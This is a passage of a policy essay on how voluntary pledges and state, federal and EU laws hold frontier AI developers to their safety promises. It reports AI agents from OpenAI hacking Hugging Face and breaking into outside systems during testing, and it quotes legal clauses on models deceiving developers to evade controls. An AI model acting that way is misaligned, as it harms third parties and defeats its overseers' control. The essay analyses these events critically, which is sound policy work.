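The Accord assigns no agency to supervise compliance and has no penalties. The business news site PYMNTS points out that it also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. Trump described the Accord as "morally binding" and "a form of protection" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

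Mowshowitz expects the signatories to comply anyway because the steps are so basic. He finds it hard to imagine a company announcing that it had no internal controls or no team to check them. He is probably right about the steps anyone can see, such as naming an auditor or setting up a committee, because reputation gives companies a reason to take them. Outsiders can't easily see whether the auditor got enough access or the committee read the reports. OpenAI already had a board committee of this kind when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and in Mowshowitz's account the committee's members either didn't hear what they needed to know or failed to act.

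The Accord's reach also counts in its favor. Mowshowitz writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been planning a separate group to set AI standards, which Meta, xAI and Nvidia opposed. All six signed the Accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House event but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Mowshowitz considers the promise to meet regularly the Accord's most valuable line because it is close to an antitrust waiver in practice. The government could still sue under competition law, but suing companies over meetings the president had endorsed would be awkward.

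The Accord's signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Under Wildeford's account of how regulation develops, the Accord would be a trial run for a statute. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, paraphrased the Accord as "We agree not to be regulated", and Eastland reports that it seeks to sidestep new government rules. The text fits both readings because it contains no date or event that would trigger legislation.

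The current system also involves state power. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. It released the model broadly after the Trump administration approved it. No statute set the conditions for that approval. The Cato Institute warns of similar discretion under the Accord, which sets no limits on how the government may respond to a breach and so gives officials wide latitude to punish companies with little justification. Companies might then fear punishment for displeasing the president as much as for breaking a safety promise, which would not make the promise more credible. A statute could reduce this danger by defining breaches and their consequences, so Cato's objection is partly an argument for legislation.

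### When regulation lends unearned credibility

Another argument against regulation is that the largest companies may write it to match what they already do. Customers and voters may then take compliance as a sign that these companies' products are safe, when it shows only that the companies haven't changed. Meanwhile, smaller rivals have to pay for the same paperwork. FTC chairman Ferguson was referring to this kind of regulatory capture when he warned of "moat digging".

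Regulation can burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose that complying with a law cost every company $20 million a year in audits, reports and legal advice. A company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, and one with $100 million would spend 20%. The large company might welcome such a law even if it didn't improve safety.

Some of the companies' proposals fit the suspicion. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, a plan for federal rules published in June 2026, lists foundations on which a safety framework could build, including the voluntary White House commitments that frontier developers had already adopted. The plan would also write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. That August, the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other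 leading companies to clarify how it would regulate frontier models. According to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, it kept the resulting rulebook private, and smaller labs were unhappy about it.

But private standards don't avoid capture. The Cato Institute concedes that smaller companies were not involved when the six signed the Accord and will have no say in rules that may eventually govern them. The Accord came out of a White House lunch, without the public debate and recorded votes that a bill usually goes through. A voluntary pledge can also create unearned confidence. The day after the signing, before any auditor had examined anything under the Accord, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it "should give people more confidence" in the technology, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

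The best reply to Ferguson is that a rule can be useful even if the largest companies already comply with it, because it stops them from abandoning the practice later. If a law had required Anthropic to keep the pause language in its old Responsible Scaling Policy, the company could not have dropped it in February 2026. A legislature can also exempt small companies by setting thresholds for revenue or computing power, though a revenue threshold alone could exempt a small company with a dangerous model. But a rule so weak that no company would ever want to break it adds no protection, and the official approval that comes with it could mislead the public.

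### How much reputation has to be worth

Without fines, the earlier condition for keeping a promise becomes *pR* ≥ *G*. The loss of reputation, *R*, must therefore be at least *G*/*p*, the gain from the breach divided by the chance of exposure. *R* includes everything the company loses through customers, employees, investors and private lawsuits once a breach is exposed.

A company with $40 billion in annual revenue could gain $1 billion by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised. If outsiders have an even chance of finding out, the company must expect exposure to cost at least $2 billion, or 5% of annual revenue, to be deterred. That is plausible for a serious scandal. The expected loss from exposure must rise to $10 billion, or 25% of revenue, if the chance of exposure is one in ten, and to $50 billion, more than the company's annual revenue, if the chance is one in fifty.

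The chance of exposure may well be low. PYMNTS reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during testing in 2026, some of the targeted organizations never noticed. If an organization can miss a break-in on its own network, the public is unlikely to notice that an AI developer cut a test short. The Cato Institute relies on external auditors to solve this problem, so its case depends on auditors being able to find violations and willing to report the companies that chose them.

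Private standards also depend on companies caring about their reputation for long enough. Suppose that public trust is worth $2 billion a year to the company in the example and would take ten years to recover after a scandal. Ignoring interest, the company stands to lose $20 billion, which is enough to deter the breach even if the chance of exposure is only one in ten. But if its executives believe that the race to build powerful AI will be over in two years and that trust will matter little afterward, they count only $4 billion of that loss, and the breach becomes profitable. Selling shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, may make a company plan further ahead because its share price depends on profits many years away, though those profits may also depend on winning the race.

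## Laws that enforce the safety standards companies write themselves

A third position is that each company should write its own safety rules and a public authority should punish it for breaking them. Ian Ayres, an American law professor and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, made the best-known case for this arrangement, called enforced self-regulation, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind for frontier AI. The European Union also relies on company-written frameworks, but it attaches them to duties that legislators wrote.

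### The design and its weak point

In Ayres and Braithwaite's design, a regulator tells each company to draft rules for its own operations and sends the draft back if it is too lax. Once the regulator approves the rules, they bind the company like law. The company runs its own compliance unit, whose head must tell the regulator if managers overrule a finding. Government inspectors spend most of their time making sure the unit does its job.

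Rules that companies write themselves can fit their products closely, and companies can propose changes when their technology changes. Managers also find it hard to dismiss their own rules as unworkable. The state keeps the power to punish violations, but it needs fewer experts because it reviews drafts instead of writing them.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. If companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims, later legislators will have more information to work with. The paper takes its slogan from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill. Several contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives AI incident reports. Few people have expertise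 in this field, which is a reason to let companies draft the standards but also a reason to worry about regulatory capture.

Laws that enforce companies' own standards may also be easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine state, European and voluntary schemes and finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A weak law may do more good than a stronger bill that fails. But a law that mirrors industry practice prevents backsliding only if companies can't lower the standard themselves.

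The main objection to these laws is that if the state can fine a company only for breaking its own rules, the company has a reason to write rules that are easy to keep. Larger fines make a written promise more believable, but they also strengthen this incentive. Suppose one company promises ten specific safeguards and another promises two. Both intend to comply, but each safeguard has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and the regulator notices every failure. The first company can expect 0.5 breaches a year and the second 0.1. At $1 million a breach, the first expects to pay $500,000 a year and the second $100,000, a difference that a large AI developer would hardly notice. At $1 billion a breach, the difference is $400 million a year, which gives the first company a strong incentive to delete eight of its safeguards.

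Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that a regulator approve the rules each company writes, a step that California's law does not include. They knew that approving rules company by company would be expensive and that regulators could grow too close to the firms, so they also wanted public-interest groups to have the regulator's information and take part in the negotiations.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026. A California Assembly analysis of the bill called its approach "very light-touch". The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

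The Act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad, adaptable AI model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about new models, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large ones must write a safety framework. The Act's penalties also apply only to large developers, so a start-up with little revenue faces no fine under the Act for ignoring its reporting duties.

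**Which risks count.** A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

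A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics. They include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the response to incidents. The framework must also address risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

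The Act requires a company to describe its approach to each topic but doesn't set a minimum. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could in effect declare that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The company would have to say so in public, however, and the embarrassment would deter one with customers to lose. Embarrassment deters less when the weakness lies in a phrase like xAI's "may utilize", which few customers will read.

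When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public doesn't see the internal-use summaries. The company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

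SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. No official has to approve the change or find the justification adequate. The wording appears to allow a company to change a rule and act under the new version before telling the public. When Anthropic dropped its pause language in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the Act required it only to publish the new version and give a reason.

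A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The office can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict. OpenAI had wanted a wider exemption. Its August 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* recommended that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's Code of Practice. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, suspected that the company's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

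A frontier developer may not stop a "covered employee" from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or retaliate against one who does. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way regardless. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

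The Act's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a skipped test while working on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Act also doesn't include journalists among the recipients of protected reports. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

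Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for violating the Act. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to follow the developer's own safety framework, missing a required report and making a misleading statement about compliance. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a safeguard that was missing for 100 days would be one violation or 100.

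SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement that companies hire outside evaluators, but they removed it from the final text, CSIS reports. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, predicted in February 2026 that audit provisions could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that, for now, enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

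### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments, and the final version largely follows California's template. CSIS notes that it omits mandatory outside evaluations and whistleblower protections, which earlier versions included. But the law gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

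Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Like New York, it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly defines catastrophic risk with California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the main novelty as a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These audits should make breaches harder to hide, but they won't improve a weak framework, because a company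 can comply fully with rules that require little.

Illinois also defers to the federal government more than California does. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that federal requirements that are at least as strict could substitute for the state's rules on risk mitigation and audits, as well as those on incident reports.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. A provider whose model took more than 10²³ operations to train must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, it must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office can extend these additional duties to a model below this threshold if it considers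 the model dangerous enough. According to CSIS, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, counted about fifteen models between the upper European threshold and the American one in May 2026, and three above the American one. These counts are rough because developers reveal little about training.

Legislators kept the four upper-tier duties broad and left the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies and others. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they meet the Act's requirements, while other companies have to show this another way. Under the Code, each signatory writes its own safety framework and gives the AI Office access to it. It must also use outside evaluators, unless it can't find qualified experts or its model is similar to one already considered safe. Yoshua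 Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework".

| Law | Who writes the standard | Who checks it | Maximum penalty | Maximum for a company with $40 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Each company, on ten required topics | The Attorney General, with incident reports and whistleblowers as sources | $1m per violation | $1m per violation |
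| New York, RAISE Act | Each company | State officials; no compulsory audit | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | $3m for a later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Each company | An independent auditor every year from 2028, and the Attorney General | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | $3m for a later violation |
| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | Legislators set the duties, experts wrote the Code, and each signatory writes a framework under it | The AI Office, and outside evaluators with exceptions | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher | $1.2bn |

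Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose the fines in the last row. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. The American laws don't give regulators the power to issue such orders. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 doesn't require a company to act on a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model it has already released.

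### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. In February 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards for such models, meant to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

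According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, so it concluded that the safeguards didn't apply.

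The dispute therefore concerns both the wording of the documents and the measurement of long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the documents ambiguous. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of such autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project answered that an older, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI couldn't be sure that the new model lacked long-range autonomy.

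SB 53's exception for good-faith statements covers only what a company says about its compliance, so an honest misreading wouldn't excuse OpenAI for failing to comply if the framework did require the safeguards. But a court would first have to decide what the framework OpenAI wrote required. OpenAI might also argue that, if the sentence in the safety report changed the framework, the company had published the change promptly, as SB 53 requires. Either way, a company that writes an unclear rule benefits from the ambiguity. In contract disputes, courts often do the reverse and interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it. SB 53 doesn't include that principle, though California's legislature could have added it.

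The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding against OpenAI had come out by then. Even without a finding, SB 53 allowed the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, whereas before 2026 it could have accused the company only of inconsistency. OpenAI also had to explain publicly how it read its own rule. Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, thought the episode "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little, essentially that a company choose a plan, follow it and be honest about it.

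### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting duty

California said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Yet the attack looks like the kind of event an incident-reporting law is meant to catch.

The definition of a critical safety incident makes that conclusion understandable. Access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the attack. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The last kind of incident, which comes closest to what OpenAI's agents did, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher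 catastrophic risk. This clause excludes behavior in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the attack began in a cybersecurity evaluation. A test of hacking skill arguably isn't a test of whether a model will deceive its developer, but the state evidently didn't find that enough to bring the attack within the law.

Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. The bill would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, even if no such harm had occurred. These incidents included a model acting without a user's request and the failure of important controls. OpenAI's lawyers could still have disputed whether the attack "demonstrably" increased such a risk, but their case would have been much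 harder to make. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which was one of its most controversial provisions.

A broader definition might not have brought the news out sooner. Counting from July 20, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, a 15-day deadline would have run until August 4 and a 72-hour deadline until July 23. OpenAI made the news public on July 21, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. The longer delay came before July 20, while OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't push a company to look for incidents.

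On August 21, 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to amend SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), which cites Chase DiFeliciantonio's reporting for Politico. The proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Developers would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models couldn't get around a company's internal controls. The passage quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* would require companies to watch for such incidents but doesn't mention reporting them to the state. On its own, that passage would make a company more likely to notice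 the next attack but wouldn't close the gap in the reporting duty.

OpenAI had strongly opposed SB 1047 and didn't back SB 53 until Newsom signed it. Diario TI cautions that this is more a change of emphasis than a documented reversal, because the company's 2025 letter to the governor never named SB 53. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI software company AI Squared, said the new requirements would push costs onto smaller developers and could shield larger ones from competition, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which gives it a good reason to want competitors to bear the same burden.

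The legislature was in the last days of its session, and it was unclear whether it could act in time. In September, OpenAI backed other California bills, including ones on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

On September 4, Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. The pact would be another company promise, though all three lawmakers had written laws meant to enforce such promises. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the lawmakers said the pact wouldn't replace government action, but that AI would probably advance faster than governments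 could act.

### Which conditions of credibility each law supplies

All three state laws slightly improve specificity, the first of the four conditions. They require large developers to address set topics, so a company can no longer leave out the risks of internal use, for example. But they don't require commitments precise enough for anyone to show that a company has broken them, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how much room for interpretation that leaves. The EU does more, because a company has to evaluate its models and mitigate their risks even if its framework is vague. "Mitigate" is also imprecise, but the Code gives regulators something more detailed to compare a company's conduct with.

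Illinois will have the best way to check compliance among the states once its audits start. California protects whistleblowers, which New York doesn't, but New York requires companies to report incidents sooner. Both states depend heavily on companies and their employees to tell them what went wrong. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and examine a model without waiting for a tip, though how useful that power is depends on the office's staff.

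The American fines are too small to deter a large company by themselves. In the earlier example, a company would gain $50 million by skipping a safeguard and lose $10 million in reputation if the breach came out. It keeps its promise only if the chance of exposure is at least *G*/(*F* + *R*), the gain divided by the sum of the fine and the reputational loss. That is 50/11, or about 4.5, with California's $1 million fine, and about 3.8 with the $3 million fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. Both are impossible, since a probability cannot exceed 1. Even if exposure were certain, California's Attorney General would have to prove 40 separate violations and win the maximum fine for each before the company's losses matched its gain. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the EU's largest fine lowers the necessary chance of exposure to 50/1,210, or about 4%.

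The state laws may still raise *R*, because a court's finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt its reputation more than a watchdog's accusation does. Prosecutors can also use other laws with other remedies. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, it alleged a public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

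None of the state laws prevents a company from weakening its framework. California's rule on publishing changes makes any weakening visible, which may deter a company that would rather not explain itself, but the rule does very little to stop a company willing to weaken its framework openly. Under the EU's rules, a company that revises its framework or even leaves the Code must still evaluate and secure its models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents, because only legislators can repeal those duties.

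## Whether AI companies have kept promises that nobody enforces

Until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, no American statute specifically required AI companies to follow their own safety promises. Their conduct in the two and a half years after the first White House commitments is therefore some of the best evidence of how far reputation alone makes them keep their promises. Much of that evidence comes from the companies themselves, so it supports only limited conclusions.

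### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues studied the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. They scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, for 480 scores in total. They used only documents that the company itself had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately assigned all 480 scores and agreed on 363, and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

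The average company earned 53% of the available points. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September.

Signing earlier probably doesn't explain why the July signatories scored higher than the September ones, since both groups had more than fifteen months to comply. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and those six had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If they are right, the scores partly measure what the companies would have done without signing.

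| Commitment | Average score | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

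The last row has two figures because the paper gives an average of 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The score of Palantir, a data-analysis company, accounts for the whole difference. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points for securing model weights, but the table of scores gives it all three points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two.

A company that scored zero on this commitment may still protect its weights, because Wang and colleagues gave credit only for publicly disclosed compliance. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their security private, since a thief could use them. The researchers found public evidence for 8 of the 48 available points, or 11 if Palantir's are counted. For the other 37 to 40, outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its promise. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so they have few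 weights to protect.

Public reporting is different, because it is the only commitment under which the companies promised to publish anything. Silence counts against a company here for a better reason than the researchers' method, and the average of 64% is close to a real compliance rate. The signatories had failed to publish more than a third of what they had promised to publish. (A company with weaker models could answer that the commitments never covered them.)

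On other commitments, the scoring is too generous to the companies. Fourteen got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, many because they make no audio or image models. All sixteen got a point for joining an AI safety forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government agency, although Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether members shared information about risks there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

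The 53% average could therefore be too low or too high. It also can't show that the promises changed companies' conduct, because Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed. In the chemical industry, researchers have been able to compare companies that signed with companies that didn't.

### Who published a safety framework

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, and the signatories had agreed to a deadline, the February 2025 summit in France. By METR's count, twelve companies had frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, so at least four of the sixteen original signatories had not published one. At least eight signatories had kept the promise in some form: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Naver, OpenAI and xAI.

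A newer but smaller count, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), assesses nine leading developers on evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven had signed in Seoul, and five of those had frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. France's Mistral and China's Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, still had none sixteen months after the deadline, and the Seoul text sets no penalty for missing it.

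The leading developers had started on their safety frameworks before the Seoul promise, so it is hard to credit the promise with them. Anthropic published its own eight months before the summit, and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. The Future of Life Institute says all five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, so some of the later improvements may owe more to the coming laws.

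The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also has a panel of seven experts grade the companies on 37 indicators. In the fourth edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

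The panel graded companies against its own idea of adequate safety, not on whether they kept their promises. Two of the indicators concern answering the institute's survey and endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and the companies had promised to do neither. The institute also has to assume that official company reports are truthful. Mistral's last place shows little about what enforcement achieves, though critics of regulation might cite it because the company is based in the EU. The evidence ends two months before the European Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

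The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements based on what competitors do, and Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

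### The pause pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's retreat is the best documented of the four. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections for more capable models. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. The pledge was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, but Anthropic dropped it nine months later.

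The new policy reverses the old escape clause. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic now starts from a lower level of future protection and adds to it only if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards work better, if the cost is comparable. Version 3.1 adds that Anthropic may pause whenever it chooses, even if the policy doesn't require it. Any company can do that, so outsiders can't use this addition to hold Anthropic to anything.

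Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. First, its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were out before the results were in. Second, the US government was now focused on competitiveness and growth, and federal safety legislation had made little progress. Third, Anthropic thought that one company might not be able to achieve the highest protections alone. It cited the research organization RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

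The third reason is weaker than it looks, because a pledge to pause matters only when the safeguards aren't ready. Discovering that they can't be ready is therefore a reason to honor the pledge. To justify not pausing, Anthropic has to rely on the argument that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. That may well be true, but it was just as true in September 2023. Anthropic says it had always expected to need help with the later levels and had hoped that, by the time it reached them, governments would see the danger and coordinate the response. By the company's own account, then, its most demanding promise depended on government action that didn't come.

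Critics don't accept that this makes the change harmless. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now regarded every developer's safety promises as worthless. He asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to lower their commitments without adding transparency in return. The institute found similar retreats at three rivals, but they face the same competition as Anthropic and may have retreated even without its example.

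Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends partly on how a breach is defined. Anthropic says that it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it never trained a model that the old rules clearly forbade. Wang and colleagues' method would record no breach, because the company withdrew the promise before it came due, but people who had relied on the promise still lost its protection.

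While it lasted, the policy seems to have changed what Anthropic did. The company says it developed better classifiers to meet the third safety level, which mainly covers models that could help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched those protections on in May 2025, and says that in unclear cases it applied them without waiting for proof that a model had passed the threshold. No publicized accident forced that step, and SB 53 was still months away. This is good evidence that a written commitment can change what a company does, although the evidence comes from the company itself. Anthropic also says the cost was reasonable.

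Anthropic has since met at least one of the goals it now calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method of bypassing its chemical and biological classifiers that would work at least as well as the combined efforts of all the outsiders in its reward program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal, had moderate confidence that it would reach it, and judged the result in its own report.

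### The British test of Mythos 5.1

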